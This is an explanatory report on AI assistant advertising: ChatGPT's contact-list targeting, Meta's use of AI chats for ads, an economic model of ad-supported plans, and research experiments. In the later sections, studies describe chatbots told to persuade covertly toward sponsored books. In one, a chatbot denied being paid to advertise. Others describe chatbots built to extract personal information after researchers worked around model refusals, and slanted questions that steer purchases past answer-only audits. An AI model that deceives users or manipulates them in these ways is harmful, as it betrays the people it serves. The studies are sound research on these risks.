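According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), an advertiser uploads a list, OpenAI checks which entries belong to ChatGPT users, and the advertiser can then aim ads at the matched users. The advertising identifiers come from Android phones. Apple's equivalent isn't among the options listed, which is consistent with many iPhone users withholding it.

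Advertisers may upload the email addresses as they are or hash them first. Hashing turns an address into a string of characters that is the same every time but hard to reverse, which hides the address from anyone who doesn't already have it. OpenAI has its users' addresses, so it can hash them and look for matches. Hashing therefore mainly protects people who aren't ChatGPT users. Cox asked whether OpenAI hashes raw lists on upload, as he said other ad systems such as Meta's do. OpenAI didn't answer and repeated that advertisers may upload either raw or hashed addresses.

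OpenAI had promised in February to build guardrails against narrow targeting. One of them is a minimum of 25,000, which 404 Media reported as entries on an advertiser's list and an OpenAI spokesperson described as matched users. If entries were enough, an advertiser could add one real phone number to thousands of invented ones and aim an ad at a single person. Counting matches would prevent this. Advertisers can use smaller lists to exclude people, so the protection also depends on whether OpenAI rechecks the audience's size after exclusions.

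The spokesperson also said OpenAI usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours, that advertisers can't see who matched, and that being on a list doesn't by itself cause an ad to appear. Cox's test is good evidence of what the system offers advertisers, but it couldn't show how well the matching works because he used no one's personal data in his ad.

Cox considers uploaded contact lists ordinary in the advertising business, and they are. But in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (2026), he doubts that most users realise an ad may have reached them because somebody uploaded their number. OpenAI's help page doesn't make this easy to discover, because it says ads use "information that stays within ChatGPT". Strictly, this means only that the information doesn't leave. Many readers will take it to mean that nothing from outside influences their ads, which is no longer true now that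 advertisers can upload lists.

### What users can control

OpenAI has introduced the controls it promised in January. Users can switch off personalisation, exclude past chats and memory, hide an ad, and delete their ad data, which OpenAI removes from its servers within 30 days. They can avoid ads by paying for Plus, or by turning ads off on the Free plan and accepting fewer messages and no access to some tools, such as image generation.

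This promise holds too, but the controls mostly cover data that the user gave to ChatGPT. When OpenAI explains what the personalisation switch does, it mentions other chats, ad history and topics, but not lists that advertisers upload. Someone who turns the switch off therefore can't tell whether a shop can still use their phone number to show them ads.

### The case for ads: paying for free access

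OpenAI mainly argues that somebody has to pay for the free service. Simo wrote that access to AI will determine whether it expands opportunity or reinforces existing divides. Ads let the company offer free users more messages and better tools than it otherwise would. This is a serious argument, especially in countries where $20 a month is a large share of a person's income.

OpenAI also argues that the ads themselves are useful, because people often come to ChatGPT to compare options and an ad may show them a small business they hadn't heard of. The company cites a partner's report that more than 80% of the visits from the partner's ChatGPT ads came from new customers. OpenAI chose this example, so it shows what can happen but is weak evidence about the typical campaign.

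In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that people rarely dismissed the ads, but it published no figures. By contrast, Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which an advertising label on a product that people had explicitly asked for made them trust the AI less, because the AI seemed less neutral. Both findings could be right, since the experiment did not measure trust over months of use.

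As with Google's free search, the access argument is weaker for personalised ads. In Europe, OpenAI sells purely contextual ads and still offers the Free plan. If this continues, it will suggest that free access doesn't depend on using past chats to target ads, although revenue from elsewhere may be subsidising European users.

### Zoë Hitzig's case against

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models. She resigned on the day the ad test began and explained why in the New York Times two days later.

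She accepted that AI is expensive and that ads, which she did not consider wrong in themselves, can be an important source of revenue. But she worried that these ads would draw on what people had told ChatGPT. Partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda, people had told it about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, creating what she called "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". She warned that advertising built on that archive could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to understand, let alone prevent.

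Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, but worried that a growing ad business would give the company strong reasons to override them in later versions. She cited the precedent of Facebook, which once promised that users would control their data and vote on policy changes, then ended the votes. The Federal Trade Commission found that Facebook had made private information public through privacy changes it presented as giving people more control. She also pointed to reports that OpenAI already optimised ChatGPT for daily active users, which may make the model more likely to flatter people.

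She also did not accept that without ads, the assistant would be only for those who can pay. Companies that profit from using AI could pay a surcharge that funds free access for others, as American phone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas and poor households. If a firm did run ads, an independent body could have binding power over how it used personal data, or users' data could belong to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interest.

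After ten months, her forecast about the first version looks right, but it is still unclear whether her forecast about later versions is. OpenAI has kept its January principles almost word for word while collecting more data for advertising. It first used conversations and reactions to ads, and has since added purchases, visits to other sites and uploaded phone numbers.

The earlier invented example supports her point about growing pressure. When contextual ads earned $15 per user, a 25% gain from personal data easily covered the costs. At $2.50 per user, the same 25% is worth only about $6 million, less than half the costs, so the firm should not use the data. Losing a user also costs the firm more as ads earn more, which offsets some of the pressure, but a fixed fine stays the same as the business grows.

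Her remedies have drawbacks. A firm that charged businesses extra to fund free users might lose those business customers to a competitor that didn't, so a law would probably have to require the surcharge. The independent body wouldn't require a price rise, but OpenAI would have to give up power over a growing source of revenue.

### Who pays when a platform adds ads

Ji and colleagues analyze more formally who bears the cost of free access. In their model, one platform offers a menu of plans and chooses three things together for each: the quality of the service, *q*; the intensity of advertising, *α*, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum); and the price, *T*. Higher quality can mean a more capable model, more computing time per answer or a larger allowance of messages.

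Ads reduce what users get from that quality. Advice may favour a sponsor, people may trust it less, or they may withhold details that the assistant needs. What remains is the effective quality, *g*(*q*, *α*). Users differ in how much they value a unit of it, *θ*, and the platform can't tell who is who. A user's benefit from a plan is

*θ* × *g*(*q*, *α*) − *T*

The platform earns money from the price users pay and from ads. Its computing cost rises at an increasing rate as quality improves. Higher quality also makes ads more valuable, because a more capable assistant can better identify what a person wants to buy.

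Customers of each plan can switch to any other plan, which limits what the platform can charge. In an invented example, a casual user values a unit of quality at $0.50 and a heavy user values it at $1. The middle plan has 24 units and costs $12, exactly what it is worth to the casual user. It is worth $24 to the heavy user, who would come out $12 ahead by buying it. The premium plan has 40 units and is worth $40 to the heavy user, so the platform can charge at most $28 for it without the heavy user switching to the middle plan.

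Now the platform puts ads in the middle plan, which lowers the plan's effective quality to 20 units. The casual user will pay only $10 for it. The heavy user would now gain only $10 by switching to the middle plan, so the platform can raise the premium price to $30. Premium subscribers then pay $2 more for the same ad-free service as before.

Ads have a different effect on people who value the service least, since they can make these people profitable to serve. Suppose users are spread evenly between *θ* = 0 and *θ* = 1, and consider someone at 0.4, who would pay 40 cents for another unit of quality. But 60% of users value the service more than he does, and improving his plan forces the platform to give all of them a better deal. In the model, this costs 60 cents, so serving him loses 20 cents per unit before computing costs. A platform that sells only subscriptions therefore gives nothing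 useful to him or anyone else below 0.5. Serving him becomes profitable if better service brings in enough extra ad revenue to cover both this loss and the computing costs.

Compared with a platform that sells only subscriptions, some users on the plans with the most advertising therefore gain, while users on partly ad-supported plans and users who pay for no ads lose. ChatGPT offers a similar range of plans. Free has ads, Go costs money and has ads, and Plus costs more and has no ads.

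This explains how a moderate cap on ads can give consumers more total benefit than either a ban or no limit. Ji and colleagues show this for some settings, but it doesn't hold for every market. Suppose a cap limits the damage to the middle plan, so that the plan keeps 22 units and sells for $11. The most the platform can charge for premium then falls from $30 to $29. A ban would lower that price to $28, but it would also remove the revenue that made the user at 0.4 worth serving.

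They also find that if computing costs fall far enough, total ad revenue can rise even though many users see fewer ads. As quality becomes cheaper to provide, the platform improves its service and reduces ads on the middle plans, where they now detract from a more valuable service. But better service also makes each remaining ad worth more.

OpenAI has competitors, unlike the monopoly in the model. A Plus subscriber who dislikes the price can move to Gemini, or to Claude, which Anthropic has pledged to keep free of ads. That limits how much OpenAI can gain by making Go less attractive. Plus cost $20 a month in the United States in December 2026, the same as when it launched in 2023, so the predicted price rise hasn't appeared. This is only weak evidence against the model, because without ads the price might have fallen.

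A bigger limitation for questions about personal data is that the model doesn't describe data collection in detail. Advertising intensity is a single number, so adding a second contextual ad and adding a first personalised one can count as the same increase. A cap could therefore mean fewer ads or less use of past chats, and the model can't show which would help users more. Privacy matters only when people notice and hold back information, so the model includes no loss for someone who never learns that a shop uploaded their phone number.

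## Meta AI: conversations used to target ads on other services

Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, still had no ads in its chats in late 2026. But Meta profits from the chats by using them to help choose the ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI's ChatGPT is also an integrated assistant, but its ads appear below the answers rather than in another app.

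Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used typed and spoken exchanges with its AI features to personalise posts, videos and ads. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that these exchanges include conversations through Meta's Ray-Ban Display smart glasses. Meta (2025) announced the policy on 1 October, when more than a billion people were using Meta AI each month, and began notifying users on 7 October.

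### From a remark to an ad

Meta's own example is hiking. Someone who chats with Meta AI about it may later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. 総務省's *利用者情報ワーキンググループ 2026年度ヒアリングシート* (2026), a questionnaire from Japan's communications ministry, contains Meta's fuller account of how it picks ads. Suppose the marathon runner asks Meta AI on Monday for trail routes near his home:

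1. Meta stores the exchange. From this and the other information it holds about him, it predicts that he is interested in trail running.
2. A shoe shop tells Meta whom it wants to reach, for example local adults who like running.
3. When the runner opens Instagram on Tuesday, Meta's system gathers the ads whose audiences he fits. It ranks them by factors such as the quality of the ad, the advertiser's budget and how likely he is to respond.
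4. The shoe shop's ad comes first and appears in his feed.
5. The shop gets a report of totals, which might show that most people who clicked were women or were using a phone.

The chat can also affect the ad ranking when no advertiser has targeted trail runners, because Meta predicts how he will respond to an ad partly from what he does on its services.

The shop can't learn from the report that he talked to an assistant, and he may not find out why he saw the ad either. Meta's "Why am I seeing this ad?" tool shows factors such as age, interests and visits to websites. It could accurately list running as one of his interests without showing that Meta learned this from a chat.

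### An assistant without ads can still serve an ad business

Meta AI's answers could be neutral even if Meta used every eligible chat for advertising, so checking the answers for bias wouldn't reveal the practice. A researcher would instead have to set up many pairs of similar accounts, have one account in each pair chat with Meta AI about a topic such as hiking, and compare the ads in their feeds over several weeks.

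The Japanese ministry put its questions to four companies. *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives the final results. LY Corporation runs Yahoo! Japan and the messaging app LINE.

| Company | Ads in its AI chat or search | Use of conversations for ads |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Search ads | Doesn't use Gemini chats for targeted ads |
| LY Corporation | Search and display ads | Matches ads to the current question; was considering past chats in August |
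| Meta | None | Uses chats of people aged 18 and over |
| TikTok | None | Doesn't use chats to personalise ads |

One advantage of Meta's arrangement for users is that no sponsor pays for a place beside the answer, so Meta has less reason to favour one in the answer itself. But Meta still gains when people talk for longer and reveal more. In Roytburg's article, an expert predicts that the next step will be bots designed to keep people talking. That would be hard to check. For example, if the runner asks about a trip to the mountains, a helpful assistant will ask when he is going and how much he wants to spend, which an advertiser would also want to know.

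### What the policy leaves out

Meta doesn't use the chats of people under 18 for ads. According to Particle's *Meta to Use Meta AI Chat Conversations to Personalize Feeds and Ads*, it also excludes encrypted messages and chats from before 16 December 2025.

Meta does not use a person's WhatsApp chats with Meta AI on their other Meta accounts unless they have added WhatsApp to the same Accounts Center. This is the settings page that helped end the German case against Facebook. People may add WhatsApp for an unrelated reason, such as sharing a WhatsApp status on Instagram, and that also lets Meta use these chats on Instagram.

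Meta also says it doesn't show ads based on conversations about religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, health, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership.

The policy doesn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Zoltan checked in December 2026 and found the same three exceptions. In its announcement, Meta said only that the change covers "most regions" and gave no reason. The most likely reason is privacy law. After the 2023 ruling on Facebook, Meta would probably need users' consent in the EU, and the UK kept most of the EU's data protection rules when it left. South Korea's privacy regulator fined Meta in 2022 for using people's activity on other sites for ads without valid consent.

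### Partial controls

Elsewhere, users can't opt out, according to NuTech Digital's *Meta AI Chats & Ads Update* (2025), which the marketing agency revised in June 2026. They can delete an interest that Meta has assigned to them, or ask to see fewer ads on a topic. Deleting "running", for example, removes that interest whether it came from a chat or from a page the user liked. Neither setting lets users tell Meta to keep using their likes but ignore their chats.

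Opting out of a use of data doesn't delete the data. Meta told the ministry that deletion on request can take 90 days, plus another 90 for backups. Meta offers no opt-out when people create an account, and reaching its settings for advertising data takes five taps in the Facebook and Instagram apps.

Not using Meta AI is the surest way to keep conversations out of the ad system, since The Keyword reports that the policy applies only to people who use the assistant. But Meta says it also collects what other people tell its AI about a person. If the runner's sister asks for gift ideas for a brother who runs marathons, Meta may learn about his hobby from her. Meta's answers don't make clear whether it would use her remark to choose his ads.

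In June 2026 Meta changed the controls again. Its *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) explains that data from other companies, such as purchases on their websites, would affect people's feeds and Meta AI's answers as well as the ads they see. The change began in July in the United States and several other countries. The runner's purchase of a tent could therefore influence what Meta AI tells him about holidays, and his reply could influence the next ad he sees.

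Meta also dropped a setting that let people disconnect this outside data from their accounts, and widened another that stops Meta from using the data to personalise what they see. Meta points out that it isn't collecting anything new and that the two settings overlapped. The single setting is simpler and covers more uses than before. But Gangwar (2026), in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*, notes that turning personalisation off doesn't stop the collection. People can no longer separate the records from their accounts, so they have to trust Meta not to use them. In its answers to the Japanese ministry, Meta describes the old setting as replaced in one place and still available in another, possibly because it copied some answers from the previous year.

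Meta's newer AI app, Muse, raised a separate concern in October. *Meta's Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Wired report that security researchers had found the app extracting information about users' contacts. The finding doesn't show that Meta used this information for ads.

### Can harmless topics stand in for excluded ones?

Meta's list of excluded topics closely follows the GDPR's special categories of data. It doesn't include debt, divorce or losing a job. If the runner asks for help with the letter accepting his better-paid job, the list doesn't stop Meta from using that chat.

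A harder problem is that people can reveal an excluded trait without mentioning it. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 users, 100 have coeliac disease and can't safely eat gluten. In one month, 60 of them ask an assistant about gluten-free flour, and so do 198 (2%) of the other 9,900 users. Someone who asks therefore has a 23% chance of having the disease, compared with 1% for the whole group.

Suppose that 24 of the 60 also ask which restaurants have a separate fryer, while only 2 of the 198 do. Anyone who asks both questions has about a 92% chance of having the disease, although both questions are about food. The numbers are invented, but the method works whenever a group asks certain questions much more often than other people do.

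In 2013, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used data from 58,000 volunteers to show that a model could infer sexual orientation from Facebook likes. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model distinguished them correctly 88% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied mainly on likes with no obvious connection to sexuality.

An ad system can target a health condition without labelling anyone as having it. If people who ask about flour and fryers often click on ads for coeliac testing kits, a system trained to predict clicks may learn to show those ads to others who ask similar questions. There is no public evidence that Meta's system does this with chats, but excluding conversations about health would not be enough to prevent it.

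*利用者情報の取扱いに関するモニタリング（2026年度）事業者回答概要* (2026), a summary of companies' answers by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, quotes a guideline that firms should in principle not use profiling to predict sensitive traits, and should get the person's specific consent if they do. The guideline classes this as desirable rather than as a basic requirement.

When the ministry asked Meta how it protects people from such profiling, Meta replied that it had removed targeting options that referred to organisations or public figures connected with health, race, party, religion or sexual orientation. An advertiser therefore can't target followers of a coeliac charity. This is a real safeguard against advertisers, but it leaves open what Meta's own ranking system may infer. Meta also says that it doesn't use specially protected information to show ads, but it doesn't say whether that includes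 traits its system has inferred from ordinary conversations.

Meta also has to decide where a topic begins and ends. American Bazaar (2026) describes a tool that shows parents what their teenagers discuss with Meta AI. The tool puts fitness under "Health and Wellbeing", together with physical and mental health. It is separate from the ad system, and Meta doesn't use teenagers' chats for ads. But Meta treats hiking as a suitable subject for advertising and, in this tool, fitness as part of health, so a question about training with a sore knee could reasonably be classed as a subject for advertising or as a health question.

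The exclusion covers only ads. Meta told the ministry that it uses specially protected information to personalise other content when people have chosen to provide it. A chat about the runner's knee could therefore bring exercise videos into his feed. If he watches them, Meta has a new record of his activity, and it is unclear whether Meta would treat that record as health information or as an interest in exercise.

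### Meta's reply: one more signal

Meta describes chats as "another signal" alongside the posts people like and the pages they follow. It says it learns of an interest in hiking from a chat just as it would from a reel about hiking. Christy Harris, a privacy and data policy manager at Meta, called the change "a natural progression of our personalization efforts", as Android Headlines reports, and said people already assumed Meta was doing this.

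The comparison is partly right, because a chat enters the same system and can lead to the same ad for boots. The 2013 study also suggests that likes already revealed a great deal, so Meta's critics can't say that inference from harmless data began with chatbots.

But a like is one tap, usually on something that other people can see, whereas a conversation can include worries that the person would never post. Meta also controls the assistant's side of the conversation, so it can influence what people disclose in a chat much more than which pages they like. And even if Harris is right that people expected the change, that doesn't mean they agreed to it.

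### The request to the Federal Trade Commission

On 30 October 2025, 36 organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to suspend the plan before it took effect. The signatories include Common Sense Media, the Consumer Federation of America and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) sets out their case.

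The groups relied mainly on a 2020 FTC order against Facebook. It requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of each new or changed practice that uses consumer data, document its safeguards and keep records for the agency. It also forbids Meta from misrepresenting how private it keeps people's information. The groups pointed out that Meta launched its AI assistants in September 2023 but did not announce until two years later that it would use the chats for ads. Its earlier notices had mentioned training AI but not advertising.

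In the letter, the groups also argued that the plan broke Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. They called it deceptive because people reasonably expect a private chat to stay out of advertising unless clearly told otherwise. They called it unfair because it caused a substantial injury that people couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits didn't outweigh.

Besides a suspension, they wanted the FTC to open an investigation and publish what it found in Meta's risk assessments. They asked for guidance that would require adults' opt-in consent for such uses of chats and ban them for minors. They also asked the agency to finish the changes it had proposed in 2023 to the 2020 order and then put on hold. Those changes would stop Meta from making money from minors' data.

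The 2020 order gives the FTC good grounds to examine the policy but weaker grounds to suspend it, because it requires Meta to assess risks but doesn't prohibit Meta from taking them. The claim of deception is also weaker for chats after December 2025, because Meta had given ten weeks' notice and had told users by email that it would use their interactions with AIs to personalise "your experiences and ads". EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta’s Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025) complains that Meta offered no assurance of heightened safeguards, but this overlooks Meta's exclusion of certain topics, which may not be fully effective.

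Whether the practice is unfair is the hardest question to decide. People can avoid it by not using Meta AI, which is much easier than leaving Facebook. But they can't use the assistant and refuse to have their conversations used for advertising. An opt-out would let them do both, with little harm to anyone but Meta.

The plan took effect on schedule, without the suspension the groups wanted. The FTC can ask Meta for its privacy reviews without announcing it, so the request to publish the findings is important. In Japan, the ministry's expert panel finished its review in autumn 2026 and recommended that the ministry quickly find out how companies use data from AI assistants for training and advertising.

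### What the chats might be worth

Meta's revenue rose 26% to nearly $65 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its expenses rose 68%, according to *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* (Hutchinson, 2026). A week later, Hutchinson reported that Meta credited its computing capacity for better advertising results (*Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*, 2026). Neither the revenue total nor Meta's explanation isolates the effect of using AI chats to target ads.

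Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from ads, so even a small improvement in targeting would be valuable. If using chats to target ads raised revenue by 0.1%, Meta would earn about $65 million more a quarter, which is only about 26 cents a year for each of a billion Meta AI users. The true figure could be lower, because Meta already knows many users' interests from their likes, or higher, because a chat may reveal that someone is about to buy something. Meta could measure the effect with a randomised test.

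## Experiments with chatbots instructed to sell or to collect personal information

Meta AI's chats carry no ads, and OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, so researchers can't learn from either assistant what happens when a firm puts a sales instruction in the system prompt. They have instead tested such instructions on their own chatbots. Some recruited people to use the chatbots, while others had models respond to invented customers, which is cheaper but can't show whether real people would buy.

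### Choosing a book

In one of the largest tests with people, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles priced at up to $10. Participants expected to receive the book they picked, but the researchers later paid them its price instead. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so someone who chose at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

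Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or a Chinese model from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

| What participants used | People | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
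| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference. The instruction worked about equally well on all five models.

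The detection score comes from a survey after the task, in which participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The score is the average share of the books they named that were actually sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of people in the plain persuasion group noticed any bias, as did 14.6% of those whose chatbot was instructed to hide it. Those who did notice were usually right about which books it had promoted, so the main difficulty was noticing any bias at all.

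The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging by the published margins of error, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Even a fall of 12 points would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is slightly weaker because the researchers ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February. OpenAI also labels its ads, but it puts them in a box below the answer, whereas the chatbot in this experiment itself argued for the labelled books.

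Chatbots instructed to hide their sales pitch sold far fewer sponsored books than those that persuaded openly, though still about twice as many as would be expected by chance. A firm that feared discovery would therefore have to accept fewer sales.

The chatbots praised sponsored books more warmly and wrote an average of 67 more words about each one than about each unsponsored book. But praise didn't predict which books people chose. The best predictor was how often the chatbot attached caveats and warnings to the unsponsored books, followed by how flatly it described them, and then by how much it personalised the pitch. The models chose these tactics themselves, so some of the correlation may exist because certain readers led the models to use certain tactics. Still, someone checking an assistant for bias should probably look at how it treats unsponsored products.

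Because the experiment covered a single session, it can't show how much more persuasive a pitch based on months of stored chats would be. The sponsored books were also chosen at random. A real advertiser would try to reach people who already liked that kind of book, which could make the effect larger.

### Were the buyers worse off?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. It fell by 1 point in the search group, a drop that could be due to chance.

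Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots really convinced people, since those who had been through a sales pitch valued their books as much as anyone else did. That seems a fair reading for novels, where one well-reviewed title may suit a reader about as well as another, but the result is much less reassuring for a loan or a flight. Most people in every group also preferred a dollar to a book priced at several dollars, so many of them can't have cared very much which book they chose, and that probably made them easier to steer.

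Persuasion changed which book people picked but had no clear effect on whether they wanted a book at all. This suggests that an operator has an incentive to use persuasion, because it could charge sponsors for winning customers from their rivals.

### Ads woven into ordinary answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, put ads into answers on topics unrelated to shopping, such as meal plans and cover letters. They gave 179 people a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. A third saw no ads, a third saw ads without labels, and a third saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link under the reply.

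The ad system worked in four steps:

1. A model sorted the conversation into one of 576 topics.
2. From the person's messages, it wrote a profile of their demographics, interests and personality.
3. The software drew one of ten products for that topic at random, in imitation of an ad auction.
4. Hidden instructions told the chatbot to work the product into its reply wherever it was relevant.

About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only four clicked it. With GPT-4o, participants rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the one without ads. Some participants had mistaken the product links for references. The groups had only about 30 people each, so small differences between their ratings mean little.

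Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, report that the ads also made the answers 3% to 4% worse on many tasks. Many users preferred the worse answers, so a firm that watched only its users' ratings could miss the decline.

Some of the ads caused problems that an ad in a box below the answer couldn't have caused. A teacher who wanted a cover letter got one in which the applicant praised Canva, a design service, as part of a hobby. Another participant asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no.

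This study provides weaker evidence than the book experiment about whether ads sell products. It mostly measured opinions, and only seven people clicked on any link in a reply. The ads also appeared whenever they were even remotely relevant, nearly eight times per conversation on average, which a commercial service would probably avoid. Fewer ads would annoy people less and might be even harder to spot.

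Tang and Shin suggest three signs of advertising to look for: a disclosure label, an unfamiliar brand, and a sudden change of tone or purpose. A label only helps people who see it. Looking for unfamiliar brands can mislead people, because well-known companies buy ads too. One participant noticed Coursera and LinkedIn in the replies and assumed that the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular.

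### Getting people to talk about themselves

A firm that wants to personalise ads has to learn about its users, and it can write the system prompt with that in mind. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Xiao Zhan and three colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that ran on one of three open models. Participants could talk about anything they liked, and they learned only afterwards that the study was about personal information. The researchers gave the chatbots four styles:

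- An ordinary chatbot had no special instructions.
- A direct chatbot openly asked for personal details throughout the conversation.
- A helpful chatbot dealt with the person's request first and then asked.
- A sympathetic chatbot did the same, but also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences, and assured the person of confidentiality.

The ordinary chatbot collected almost no personal information. The direct chatbot and the helpful chatbot collected the most, in similar amounts, and the sympathetic one collected less than they did but more than the ordinary one. Zhan and colleagues still call sympathy the clear winner because of how people reacted to the direct and helpful chatbots.

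Participants complained that the direct and helpful chatbots asked for too much, and many gave false details. The researchers confirmed 40 such cases, mostly by checking participants' answers against their recruitment records. Of these 40 participants, 33 had talked to the direct or helpful chatbot, four to the sympathetic one and three to the ordinary one. The totals for each style include false details, so they overstate how much accurate information the direct and helpful chatbots collected.

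Participants trusted the sympathetic chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, and none reported discomfort with it. A third of the conversations with the direct chatbot contained signs of discomfort. One person said it felt like an interrogation. Another had asked the helpful chatbot for advice on changing jobs and was annoyed when it asked for a name and age instead of skills.

The best style for a chatbot that collects personal information depends on what its operator wants. A fraudster who needs one fact and will never deal with the victim again might do well enough with a chatbot that asks bluntly. An operator that sells ads needs true information and users who return, so a sympathetic style seems much more effective. Sympathy is also harder to object to, because a well-meant assistant would show it too.

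The researchers also tried an ordinary form that invited people to share details before the chat in return for a more personal service. Only 24% filled in anything, whereas more than 90% of those who used one of the three chatbots instructed to collect personal information disclosed some. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, which advertisers have long wanted. They mentioned health and income less often.

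All three models refused when the researchers simply told them to ask for personal information, so they had to work around this safeguard. An integrated firm wouldn't need a workaround, because it decides what its model refuses. The largest model collected more personal information than the two smaller ones, which suggests that today's much stronger models could collect even more. But the largest model often asked several questions at once, which people noticed.

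### Questions that favour the sponsor

A question can also earn money without collecting anything sensitive. The sponsored questions in the first section raised the value of an ad slot by revealing what the user wanted. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tests whether a question can also change the recommendation, even when the system making the recommendation has no information identifying the sponsor. The study had no human participants and represented customers as sets of numbers.

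In one example, a customer chooses between two pairs of headphones. Each pair has a score out of ten for three qualities, here called sound, comfort and battery life.

| | Sound | Comfort | Battery | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| Headphones B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |

Suppose B's maker is the sponsor. The assistant asks which matters more, comfort or battery life. This customer cares mostly about sound, giving it 68% of the weight, with 22% for comfort and 10% for battery. The honest answer is "comfort", so the recommender picks B, the more comfortable pair. The value of each pair to the customer is the weighted score, minus a small deduction for B's higher price:

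- A: 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.76
- B: 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.22 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.6 − 0.03 = 0.52

The customer should have bought A, but the question left out the one thing A was good at. Nobody lied, and the recommendation fits everything in the conversation. A second customer, who gives comfort a weight of 68% and sound 22%, would give the same answer and be right to buy B. Someone who read only the two conversations couldn't tell which customer had bought the wrong headphones.

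Li ran 40 such cases with three kinds of instruction. When the model had to ask a neutral, useful question, the recommender picked the sponsored product 40% of the time. The figure was also 40% with a mild commercial instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit from the sponsored product but told the model to stay helpful. It rose to 70% when the instruction was to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's. Under that last instruction, twelve customers got a worse product than they would have after a neutral question, and none got a better one.

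It is encouraging that the mild instruction failed, but it was tested on only one model and 40 very similar cases. The 70% result calls for even more caution, because it shows only that the method works on customers who answer one question and never add anything. A real shopper might well say "actually, I mostly care about sound", and stating such a preference before the assistant asks anything is probably a decent defence.

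An AI judge checked 20 of the slanted conversations and found every recommendation consistent with what the customer had said. The same judge flagged all 20 when asked whether the assistant's question had covered the main trade-off. An audit of only an assistant's answers could therefore pass a system whose questions were slanted.

### What a model can infer from ordinary text

People can reveal personal information to a model without answering any personal questions. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) describes the early research on this. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer a wide range of personal attributes from small clues in the wording of a text. In their best-known example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. Peters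 and Matz later found that models could predict personality from social media posts about as well as systems trained specifically for that task.

Those studies mostly used public posts, but Tang and colleagues' chatbot profiled people from less than half an hour of conversation. It started with details such as age range, gender and occupation, then added interests and personality traits as the conversation continued. One participant called it "psychic" for working out that they had a postgraduate degree. Another found their own profile partly wrong but still creepy.

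Personality seems to be harder to infer than facts about someone's life. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared models' guesses with people's scores on a short personality questionnaire. DeepSeek's model scored −0.02 and GPT-4.1 scored −0.04 at judging whether a person was outgoing. A score of zero means no better than chance. People don't always show in conversation how outgoing they are. However, *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites work that did infer personality traits from free-form chats, and other work in which personal details leaked gradually over repeated conversations. An assistant with memory has an advantage there because it can accumulate clues across conversations.

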